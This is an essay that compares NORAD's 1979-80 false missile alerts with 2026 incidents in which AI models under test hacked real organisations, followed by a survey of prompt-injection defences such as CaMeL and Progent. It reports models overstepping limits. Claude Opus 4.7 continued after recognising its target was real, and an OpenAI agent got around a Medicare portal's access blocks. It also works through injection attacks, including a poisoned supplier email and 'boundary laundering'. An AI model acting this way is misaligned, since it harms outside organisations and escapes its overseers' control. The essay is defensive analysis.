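On 9 November 1979, screens at several US military command posts showed a massive Soviet missile attack. The attack was a test scenario that had somehow entered the live warning computers. In 2026, AI developers discovered that test environments they believed were closed had internet access, which had let their models break into real organisations' systems during practice exercises.

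Test systems pose a particular problem among auxiliary systems because they have to be realistic. The 1979 scenario had to look like a missile attack, and the practice targets in the 2026 AI evaluations had to look like companies. If someone connects a test system to a live one by mistake, the screen may show no sign of it.

### The simulated attack of 1979

The North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US and Canadian command, processed missile warnings on computers inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. The computers collected reports from satellites and radars and sent the results to other command posts, including those at the Pentagon and the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the nuclear bombers.

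The General Accounting Office, which audits the US government for Congress, reported in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) that the system had 84 computers and more than 10 million software instructions. It was five years behind schedule, so NORAD had to keep developing and testing software for a system it was already using to watch for missiles.

NORAD officials had recognised the danger and recommended a separate computer as an "isolated" means of testing, but the request failed for lack of funds, according to the National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012). The November test simulated a third world war and, according to the U.S. Space Force, was meant to run on an off-line backup system.

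The simulated attack instead appeared on NORAD's regular warning display and simultaneously on screens at SAC and the Pentagon. UPI (2019) reported that alarms sounded at several defence sites. Robert Gates, who later became defence secretary, wrote in his memoirs that Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, got a phone call reporting about 250 missiles, then another reporting 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling Carter when a third call told him that other warning systems showed no launches.

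Gates heard this story from Brzezinski. NORAD officers later told a senator that they had almost immediately seen "a very high probability" of a false warning. Both accounts could be true if NORAD's doubts took several minutes to reach the White House.

By then, ten fighters had taken off. The aircraft from which the president would command US forces in a nuclear war had also taken off, without the president or the defence secretary on board. Five days later the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, sent Carter a message calling the incident "fraught with a tremendous danger".

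The command posts could check the warning because they did not depend entirely on NORAD's computers. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a Senate report by Hart and Goldwater (1980), explains that the satellites and the main radar for submarine-launched missiles also sent their data directly to the four main command posts. Staff could therefore compare NORAD's results with the sensors' own data, whereas the signallers on the Cambrian line had no second source on their screen.

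### The $16 million test facility

Early press reports blamed a NORAD employee for loading the wrong tape, an account the National Security Archive calls a distortion. In March 1980 NORAD's commander, General James Hartinger, wrote that he was not sure whether a person, a computer or both had caused the alert, and NORAD could never reproduce the exact failure. GAO attributed the false alerts of 1979 and 1980 to procedural errors and inadequate software checks on outgoing messages. Of these two causes, procedural error fits the November alert, but the category is broad and does not explain how the scenario got from one system to the other.

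NORAD's remedy was to build a test facility elsewhere in Colorado Springs, which cost $16 million and had computers that did the same job as those in the mountain. Hart and Goldwater describe it as "electrically and physically separated" from the live system. NORAD could then develop software and put it under heavy load without any connection through which simulated missiles could reach a command post. The separation protects against both a person breaking the rules for loading test data and a computer fault that moves the data by itself, so NORAD did not need to know which had happened. A new rule about loading test data would have helped only in the first case.

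The facility began operating on 29 September 1980, nearly eleven months after the alert. Its approvals took less than two months instead of the usual 12 to 18, so the government could evidently act quickly once the danger had embarrassed it.

GAO concluded that this type of false alert "should not recur". That seems right as long as nobody brings test data back into the mountain by another route. Engineers still had to move finished software there from the test facility, and they could have carried over a test scenario left in the package.

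### The false alerts of June 1980

At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, before the test facility opened, a SAC display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC phoned NORAD, whose staff had no sign of a launch. SAC's bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles. Later, the Pentagon's display showed submarine-launched missiles.

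This time the cause was a faulty 46-cent chip in the equipment that assembled NORAD's outgoing messages. NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were working, and these had the same format as a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The faulty chip replaced some of the zeros with twos, so a message meaning "no missiles" could become one meaning 2 or 200.

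A separate test facility would not have prevented this, because its computers, though equivalent to the live ones, would not have contained that particular chip. The facility also did not address sensor errors. In October 1979, for example, a radar in Oregon mistook an incoming space object for a submarine-launched missile, according to the National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980*.

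To find the fault, NORAD ran the live system again in the same configuration, still connected to the other command posts. On 6 June the error recurred, and SAC's crews started their engines again. The White House memo *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that day, notes that the president's airborne command post did not move this time. Seven months after the November alert, NORAD had again set off an alarm by testing on the live system. NORAD might have avoided this alarm by switching to its backup computers first, but it switched only afterwards.

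Realistic test data is harder to recognise as false than the output of a broken chip. Staff recognised the chip's warnings in June as false because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different command posts were seeing different things. In November, the last two clues were probably missing or much weaker, because the test scenario simulated a plausible attack and the same picture appeared on every screen.

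NORAD changed the line-check messages so they no longer looked like warnings, and added checks that each outgoing message matched the data it came from. It also installed a display of what it was sending to the other command posts, which it previously could not see. SAC told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's data with data from the sensors before alerting the bombers.

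Harold Brown, the defence secretary, warned Carter to expect more false alerts but trusted "human safeguards" to contain them, as they had contained these. Scott Sagan, a Stanford professor whose argument the National Security Archive summarises, was less confident, because a Soviet missile test or a political crisis at the same moment could have made the officers more nervous. Hart and Goldwater worried about the opposite mistake, that the staff might not have recognised a real attack if it had followed a burst of false data.

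### Anthropic's cyber evaluations

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, during an evaluation. Anthropic then searched the records of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a Claude model had entered real systems in six of the 141,006 runs reviewed, affecting three organisations Anthropic had not meant to test.

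The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to retrieve a secret from a fictional organisation's computers. Irregular, an outside company, supplied the test environments. Anthropic told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines it used did have access, and neither company knew. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies.

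| Model | What it reached | What it did when signs emerged that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, four runs | One organisation, including several hundred rows of live data | Recognised in every run that the system was real, and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5, one run | 15 outside systems, and further systems belonging to a security company | Suspected it early on, then concluded that it was still in a simulation |
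| An internal research model, one run | One company's application | Concluded that the target was real, and stopped |

Mythos 5 believed it was in a simulation partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026. Anthropic sees a possible sign that newer models behave better, but warns that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison.

The instruction about internet access described a barrier that did not exist. It may have done more harm than saying nothing, because it gave the models a reason to treat every company they found as fictional. Anthropic acknowledges that telling the models the truth might have changed their behaviour, and that it never told them which systems were off limits.

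The earliest incidents were in April, and the mistake went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day and had identified the three incidents by 24 July. It told Irregular and tried to contact the affected organisations on 27 July. It reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything.

Trying to reach a harmless outside website from each test machine would have taken minutes and exposed the open connection before the first run. Reading a sample of the transcripts would probably not have revealed the problem much sooner, because a random 1,000 of the 141,006 runs would have had only about a 4% chance of including any of the six.

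Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning how well their behaviour matches what people want. The open connection supports this view, because without it no model could have reached anyone. But all three models had a connection and only one stopped, and Anthropic says Mythos 5 fell short of ideal behaviour. The models also ran without the classifiers and monitoring that accompany Anthropic's public products. Removing these is reasonable when measuring what a model can do, but it leaves the test environment as nearly the only barrier.

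Anthropic says it is making the repairs as if it were solely responsible. It promised continuous monitoring of test transcripts, better tools for investigating them and stricter checks on suppliers. It was also discussing an independent review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

### Meta, Google and a shared supplier

Meta disclosed a similar incident on 5 August. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) quotes Meta's statement that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given one of Meta's models internet access during a test. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and reported that it had changed the other company's internal systems. Changing systems is potentially worse than reading data because the owner has to find and undo the changes. It is unclear how long the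 open connection went unnoticed.

Meta said it was investigating and attributed the mistake to Irregular. US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that the incident also raised questions about Meta's containment, its monitoring and how it authorises tests with reduced safeguards. A company that hires a supplier to run a dangerous test still chooses the model and the safeguards, and it can ask for proof that the environment is closed.

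Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* acknowledges that internet access was "unintentionally made available" in a few cases. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) quotes Irregular's statement that it had no "current open issues", and reports that an OpenAI model had also compromised an outside organisation during one of Irregular's tests. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem* notes that Irregular did not disclose the total number of incidents.

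Three competitors therefore had the same kind of failure at the same supplier. Outside testers can catch what a developer's own staff miss. But when several developers use the same tester, its mistakes become a common cause of failure, like a fault in a component shared by a plant's control and safety systems.

Less information is available about Google's case. bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian news report mostly about another incident, states that Google's Gemini model entered three real companies' systems during a cybersecurity test in May 2026. It describes the test as controlled, so the model was presumably meant to stay inside the test environment. The report does not identify who was responsible for that boundary, when Google found the error or what Google changed. It calls this the first known case of its kind, but Anthropic's earliest incidents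 happened a month earlier.

### The Medicare statistics portal

An OpenAI agent that breached an Australian government website, by contrast, was supposed to be using the internet. OpenAI had asked an unreleased model to research public spending on medicine. The model visited a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the portal blocked its access to some of the information it was looking for. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying that the agent "found a way around those blocks".

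The agent opened both public and non-public files. OpenAI said that the non-public files contained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that it found no evidence of access to patients' records. The portal was a standalone system, and Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said that the main Medicare system had not been compromised. The agent got past the barrier around the portal's own files but apparently did not reach the patients' records, which were kept separate from the statistics.

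The breach took place on 18 June in the United States, which was already 19 June in Australia. Documents that the government later gave to parliament, described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, show how slowly the news travelled:

| Date in Australia | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
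| 10 September | OpenAI emailed an address for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia, which runs Medicare, found the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirmed the weakness and took the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national AI Safety Institute were informed | 92 |

OpenAI thus knew for at least 29 days before it told anyone in the government, and the portal stayed online with the same weakness during that time. Even an incomplete warning would have let Services Australia take the portal offline a month earlier. At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he said the company had wanted to understand the facts first but had since learned that it is "better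 to inform even with partial information". He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI now promises to notify affected organisations immediately and is reviewing its agents' activity back to November 2025. In KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*, Kwon said that OpenAI also monitors models in real time during training, with an alarm for unintended internet use. He said this let OpenAI report a later incident to the New South Wales government within 48 hours. That is much faster than 83 days, although one case doesn't prove that the alarm catches everything.

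OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to have AI models examine about 50 petabytes of old records. At that rate, about a month's spending would equal the cost of NORAD's test facility, although a dollar bought much more in 1980. OpenAI also said it had informed more than 100 organisations of incidents.

The Australian government asked for the portal's data to move to data.gov.au, its newer, better protected open data site. If only the public statistics move there, an agent that gets past a block on that site will reach less data.

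### Test data coming in and test agents going out

In 1979, test data entered NORAD's live missile warning system, which displayed it as though it were real. In 2026, AI agents under test acted on live systems. Both incidents broke Biba's rule against writing from a lower integrity level to a higher one. NORAD's test scenario followed a fixed script, but an agent can use each reply it receives to choose its next action, so one open connection can lead to many organisations.

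NORAD's test disrupted its own warning system, where trained officers were watching and could check other sensors, so they found the mistake within minutes. Anthropic's tests disrupted outsiders, and the people who could have recognised a break-in as real did not know that any test was under way. Inside the test environment, a successful break-in looked like progress in the exercise.

Anthropic already had something like NORAD's remedy. Its evaluations ran on dedicated infrastructure with no access to its sensitive internal systems or customer data. This protected Anthropic from the models but did not protect anyone else, because the infrastructure was open to the internet. NORAD's facility worked because it had no connection to the live system it could harm. An AI model that can attack computers could harm any system it can reach, so equivalent isolation would require having no connection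 to any live system.

A one-way link could bring real data into either kind of test facility and let nothing out. NORAD could have replayed recorded sensor data this way, and an AI developer could supply a saved copy of public websites. But an agent cannot search the live web over such a link. An allowlist would probably have permitted access to the portal in the Medicare case, because the portal was a legitimate source of statistics.

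Some evaluations may need the internet to be realistic, and Anthropic has called for a discussion of when that is worth the risk. An open connection is a risk even when the testers know about it. ComplexDiscovery reports that the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave agents internet access, with the developers' cyber classifiers turned off, and recorded 19 unsanctioned actions, though it found no resulting harm. During tests like these, someone needs to watch what leaves the test environment and be able to cut it off, much as NORAD's officers needed a display of the warnings they were sending to everyone else.

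## Deciding what an agent may write by where its data came from: CaMeL

If an engineer asks an agent to update a plant's database from a supplier's email, the agent's token and sandbox must both allow it to read the mailbox and write to the database. If an attacker has added a sentence to the email, the agent may use this access to make a change the engineer didn't want. The token and sandbox can't prevent this, because they allow the write whatever the agent's reason for making it.

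The model receives the engineer's request and the email as one stream of text. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that no known method reliably makes a model obey one part of that text and treat the rest only as data. Prompt injection is therefore a boundary problem, because the model may follow instructions in the email as if the engineer had given them.

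*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, introduced CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning". CaMeL puts this boundary outside the model. It tracks where each piece of data came from and uses that to decide what the agent may do with it.

### Why a filter gives no guarantee

A simpler defence is to have another model scan incoming text for hidden instructions. Willison objects that even a 99% detection rate is too low for application security, because attackers look for the 1% that gets through. If each new wording had an independent 1% chance of passing, an attacker would have about a 50% chance of success within 69 attempts. An attacker with a copy of the filter could also test wordings privately and send only one that passes.

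Detection rates also depend on which attacks the testers try. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) tested three detectors on AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives agents 97 ordinary tasks involving email, messaging, banking and travel, and plants malicious instructions in the material they read. All three missed many attacks and raised many false alarms.

Newer models resist injected text better, but large-scale tests with adaptive attackers found successful attacks against every frontier model evaluated (cited in Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026, *Can CaMeLs Talk?*). A filter can still reduce the number of attacks that reach the agent, though it can't justify a claim that text in an email will never change a safety limit.

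### One model plans and another reads

CaMeL builds on *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023), which proposed dividing an assistant's work between two models. One has tools but never sees untrusted text, and the other reads untrusted text but has no tools. CaMeL works as follows:

1. The planning model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the available tools. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, before anyone has opened an email.
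2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores each tool's output in a variable without showing it to the planning model.
3. If the program needs a fact from a piece of text, the interpreter gives the text to the quarantined model. This model returns a value in a set format, such as a number or an email address.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its origin and with who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their labels.
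5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against that tool's policy. It then allows the call, refuses it or asks the user.

The labels and policies correct a weakness in Willison's original pattern. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. Text hidden in the notes can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead. The assistant then follows its original plan but sends the document to the attacker. CaMeL's interpreter records that the address came from the notes, so a policy can require the user's approval before the assistant sends anything there.

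### A supplier's email and a calibration limit

Suppose a plant's calibration database holds a drift limit for each pressure transmitter, meaning how far its reading may be off before technicians must recalibrate it. The limit for transmitter PT-104 is 0.5%. An engineer asks the agent to find the new limit in the supplier's latest email and enter it. The planning model writes:

```
email = latest_email(sender="supplier")
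limit = ask_quarantined_model("New drift limit for PT-104, in percent", email, number)
set_limit(instrument="PT-104", value=limit)
```

The supplier's new limit is 0.25%, but an attacker who controls the supplier's mailbox has written 5% and added an instruction to raise the limits on all the other transmitters. The instruction has no effect, because the planning model never reads it and the quarantined model has no tool for changing limits. However, the quarantined model still returns the 5, which is a valid number. If the plant accepted it, PT-104 could read 5% low without anyone having to recalibrate it, and would show 2.6 bar when the pressure was about 2.74.

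Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, use a compact notation for labels. Each label is a set that can contain U for untrusted and S for secret, and a computed value gets the union of the labels of everything that went into it. Nothing in this example is secret:

| Value | Origin | Label |
|---|---|---|
| `"PT-104"` | The engineer's request | { } |
| `email` | The mailbox | {U} |
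| `limit`, which is 5 | The request and the email | { } ∪ {U} = {U} |

The policy for `set_limit` allows a write only if neither argument depends on untrusted data:

U ∉ label(instrument) ∪ label(value)

Here the union is {U}, so the interpreter blocks the write. It would also block the genuine 0.25, because the policy depends only on where the number came from.

This is close to Biba's rule against writing to a higher integrity level, with the email at a low level and the database at a high one. CaMeL differs mainly in assigning levels to individual values. Under Biba's low-water mark policy, the whole agent would drop to the email's level on reading it and could no longer write to the database. A CaMeL agent can read any number of emails and still enter a limit that the engineer typed. The planning model follows something like Biba's strict reading rule, since it reads only the request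 and other trusted text.

### What a person's approval changes

The interpreter can ask the engineer to approve the change instead of refusing it, showing that the write would raise PT-104's limit from 0.5% to 5% and that the new number came from the supplier's email. Approval should apply only to this write. The email stays untrusted, and a different number taken from it later needs its own approval. Garby and colleagues make approval an explicit command, `endorse`, which an auditor can find in the program. They prove that using this command to raise trust in a value does not weaken the protection of secrets.

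The approval must not come from the email. Iyer and Babu allow only trusted steps, such as a confirmation by the user, to create evidence of authorisation, so a claim in the email that the engineering department has approved the change does not count as evidence. They acknowledge that their method does not catch a wrong argument passed to a tool once someone has authorised the tool.

The engineer's approval authorizes the write even if the number is wrong. An engineer who checks the manufacturer's data sheet will probably notice that 5% is wrong, but one who approves it without checking will put the attacker's number in the database.

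The same thing can happen without an approval box. If the agent summarises the email and the engineer then types "set PT-104 to 5%", the interpreter labels the number trusted because it is now part of a request. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, suggest scanning the agent's answers for suspicious text, but this is another filter and has the same weakness. A label also can't show whether a number is right. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, distinguish data that influenced a decision from evidence that supports it. A log may record that a piece of data influenced a decision without establishing that it supports the decision. They reviewed 71 works on tracing what agents do and found little reporting of records that reveal tampering. An intruder who can alter the labels or the log can hide where a bad limit came from.

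### What CaMeL prevented and what it cost

Debenedetti and colleagues claimed that CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo. In mid-2025, Tallam and Miller gave its completion rate on the benchmark as 67%. Later tests by other researchers mostly support the claim about security, but some found that CaMeL left many more tasks unfinished.

*SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing defence, reports a test of CaMeL's released code on the full benchmark. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. SecureClaw's developers had to adapt CaMeL's code to run the test, which may have hurt its performance.

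Peters-Gill and colleagues used a version of AgentDojo in which one agent delegates work to others. They ran 949 attacks on each of five models, with and without CaMeL in every agent:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
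| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% |

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack on its own, but the attacks were fixed, and an adaptive attacker might do better. The researchers ran CaMeL with no policies, so the figures measure only how well it protects the plan. Without a policy on `set_limit`, the false 5% limit would have gone straight into the database.

Turning the policies on costs more tasks. Garby and colleagues found that it halved the number of AgentDojo's banking tasks that CaMeL completed.

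Separating planning from reading makes tasks harder even without CaMeL's policies, because the planning model has to write code to handle a tool's output before seeing any. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to document the format of every tool's output in advance. CaMeL without policies still reduced the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points on 112 tasks from another benchmark, AssetOpsBench. The loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, so it may shrink as models get better at planning.

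CaMeL also uses more tokens, the units of text that a model processes. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports a token overhead of 1.88 times for a version that operates a computer through its screen. This figure is not from AgentDojo, and the overhead will vary with the task. A similar version of Fides, another design that tracks where data came from, had an overhead of 29.6 times because it called the planning model again at every step with the full history, while CaMeL's version planned only once.

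### Gaps in the tracking

Even for attacks like those in the benchmark, 0 successes in 629 attacks is statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.5%. CaMeL's design is a stronger reason to trust it, because the planning model can't follow instructions in text it never receives. But the design protects only what the interpreter tracks.

Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL could leak secrets. Suppose a program sets a variable called `rich` to true, then changes it to false if a bank balance is below a threshold. If the balance is high, the program never changes the variable, so CaMeL does not label it secret. But its value reveals that the balance is high, and the program can send an email that depends on it. An attacker cannot use an email to insert this code into the plan, though a plan could contain something similar by accident.

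CaMeL has another leak in how it retries failed programs. Whether a policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, and CaMeL's tracking does not cover the loop that restarts the program. Each attempt may therefore reveal one bit of the secret, and enough attempts could reveal all of it.

Garby and colleagues built their own system, with machine-checked proofs of the interpreter's security properties. On the banking tasks, its agent completed about as many tasks as CaMeL without policies, and only two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. A proof that labels follow the data does not ensure that the policies forbid everything an attacker might want.

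Untrusted data can also influence which part of a fixed plan runs. If the engineer asks the agent to apply urgent changes immediately and open a ticket for the rest, an attacker can get a change applied immediately by writing "urgent" in the email. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "branch steering" and do not count it as a violation, because both branches were already in the plan. The engineer could avoid this by not letting the email determine whether a change needs review.

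### Rules about the operation itself

CaMeL can't plan some useful tasks. Shi et al. give the example of a user who asks an agent to do whatever a colleague's to-do email says. The planning model cannot read the email, so it cannot determine which tools the task needs.

Their system, Progent, lets the agent read the email but checks each tool call against a list of rules. It refuses anything that no rule allows. For the calibration database, a rule could be:

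allow `set_limit` when instrument = "PT-104" and value ≤ 0.5

This rule rejects the attacker's 5 and accepts the supplier's 0.25 without human approval. It would also accept a malicious 0.01, which would make technicians recalibrate constantly, so it needs a lower bound too. The plant could combine CaMeL's labels with Progent's rules, accepting emailed limits within a narrow, tested range and requiring an engineer to approve any others.

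A language model drafts Progent's rules from the user's request and can propose changes as the agent learns more. Since injected text could influence those proposals, a separate program, a logical solver, compares the old rules with the new. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that policy P allows, Progent applies a new policy P′ automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Lowering the maximum from 0.5 to 0.25 satisfies this condition. Raising it to 5 does not, so someone has to approve the change.

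With GPT-4o as the agent, Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, while completing about as many tasks as the undefended agent. On another benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. In both tests, Progent automatically approved every proposed expansion, to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion on AgentDojo, no attacks succeeded. In *SecureClaw*'s comparison, Progent completed 59 ordinary tasks, about twice as many as CaMeL, but at least 20 of the 629 attacks (more than 3%) succeeded.

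*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies mandatory access control, in which fixed central rules override whatever an agent or its user decides. Its system, SEAgent, labels agents, tools and databases, records how information passes between them, and blocks forbidden paths. In one example, guests at a smart home can leave messages for the owner, and an agent reading them might find an instruction to open the front door. A suitable rule would block any path from a guest's message to the door, however the guest worded it.

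SEAgent blocked every attack in AgentDojo and a second benchmark. In separate tests, it completed as many tasks as an unprotected agent. It used over 38% fewer tokens in the multi-agent tests. The researchers assumed that the tools were trustworthy, and SEAgent's protection depends on someone labelling everything correctly.

Neither CaMeL's origin rule nor the Progent rule above checks whether the engineer had authority over PT-104. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking this for each tool call, based on the operation, its arguments, who delegated the work to whom, and where the content behind the request came from. If the engineer is responsible only for PT-104 but the agent's database account can change every transmitter, the check would refuse a change to PT-201, because the engineer could not delegate authority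 over it.

| Design | What it checks | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Where the arguments came from | AgentDojo, in *SecureClaw* | 0 of 629 |
| Progent | Tool names and argument values | AgentDojo, by its developers | 1.0%, down from 39.9% |
| SEAgent | The path that information took to a tool | AgentDojo and InjecAgent, by its developers | 0% |
| Authorisation of each call | Operation, arguments, delegation and origin | None, since this is a proposal from a review of 89 sources | No result |

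These results don't give a fair ranking, because the tests used different models, settings and sets of attacks.

### Who writes the policies, and how much they block

All these designs need someone to decide what to allow. Tallam and Miller warn that an organisation with hundreds of tools can end up with duplicated and inconsistent policies, and suggest keeping shared rules in one place. Progent lets a model draft the rules, but the model can get them wrong. Most failures of the drafted rules on ASB involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Handwritten rules reduced successful attacks on ASB to zero.

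*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) argues that hand-written rules are error-prone too, and that malicious text could cause Progent to relax its rules. Progent's latest version, from May 2026, addresses the second problem by comparing the old and new policies, as long as nobody approves a bad expansion of the policy.

Writing the policies by hand seems manageable for a calibration database. It may have only a few operations that change anything, and engineers already know who should use them. Writing policies for a general office assistant is much harder because its users may ask for almost anything.

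Users may also tire of approvals and begin to approve everything, as Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge. In Progent's AgentDojo tests, only 6% of policy updates needed approval. At that rate, an agent that made 200 updates a day would ask for approval 12 times. Tallam and Miller would let read-only actions proceed after a basic check, ask for quick confirmation of changes within the user's own files, and keep the strictest approval for actions that are irreversible or affect outsiders.

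Fewer prompts will not help if the policy blocks useful work. Some researchers accept this limitation. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describes a paper whose designs deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks. That suits the calibration database, where after a refusal the engineer spends a minute checking the number and typing it in. It is much less suitable for an assistant that handles hundreds of emails a day, since users may turn the protection off.

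### When safe agents combine

Giving every agent its own copy of CaMeL does not make the whole system safe. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed this with three agents, each running CaMeL without policies. A coordinating agent asked a database agent for information about job applicants, then asked a notification agent to send a summary to Julie on Slack. The researchers had planted in the database an instruction to email the information to an outsider.

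The database agent and the coordinator treated the planted text as untrusted, and their plans did not change. But the coordinator put the summary into its message to the notification agent, which treated the whole message as a trusted request. The notification agent's planning model read the planted instruction and added the email to its plan. The researchers call this "boundary laundering", and every successful attack on CaMeL in their tests used it.

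The proposed repair, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into instructions, which the receiving planning model may read, and data, which stays hidden from that model and keeps its labels. The interpreter blocks a call if the instructions contain anything from a tool's output. With this change, no attacks succeeded on any of the five models, and the average success rate on AssetOpsBench fell by only another 3.2 points.

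Agents' permissions can also combine through shared data, even if the agents never message each other. Suppose one agent at the plant can edit calibration records but not drift limits. A second agent can relax the limit for any transmitter with a clean record, but can't edit the records. An attacker who tricks the first agent into writing a false clean record could get the second to relax the limit, even though each agent stays within its permissions. If the database doesn't store labels with its records, the false record looks as trustworthy as one written by a technician.

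In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) proposes looking for such combinations before deployment. His method connects two agents if their combined permissions reach widely enough and they can communicate, either directly or by one writing something the other reads. It then looks for combinations that would let agents obtain an approval, manipulate a decision or cross between separate parts of an organisation.

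A plant with 20 agents has 380 ordered pairs to consider, so software would have to do most of this analysis. A connection shows only that influence is possible. The organisation sets the threshold for how wide a reach counts, and a low threshold will produce many warnings about harmless pairs, while a high one may miss a dangerous pair. The analysis does not block anything at run time, and Surapani and colleagues list limiting combined permissions among the main unsolved problems in current systems.

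At the plant, the simplest fix is to let only technicians mark a calibration record as clean. The agent could still draft the record, but the limit would not change until a technician had checked the transmitter.
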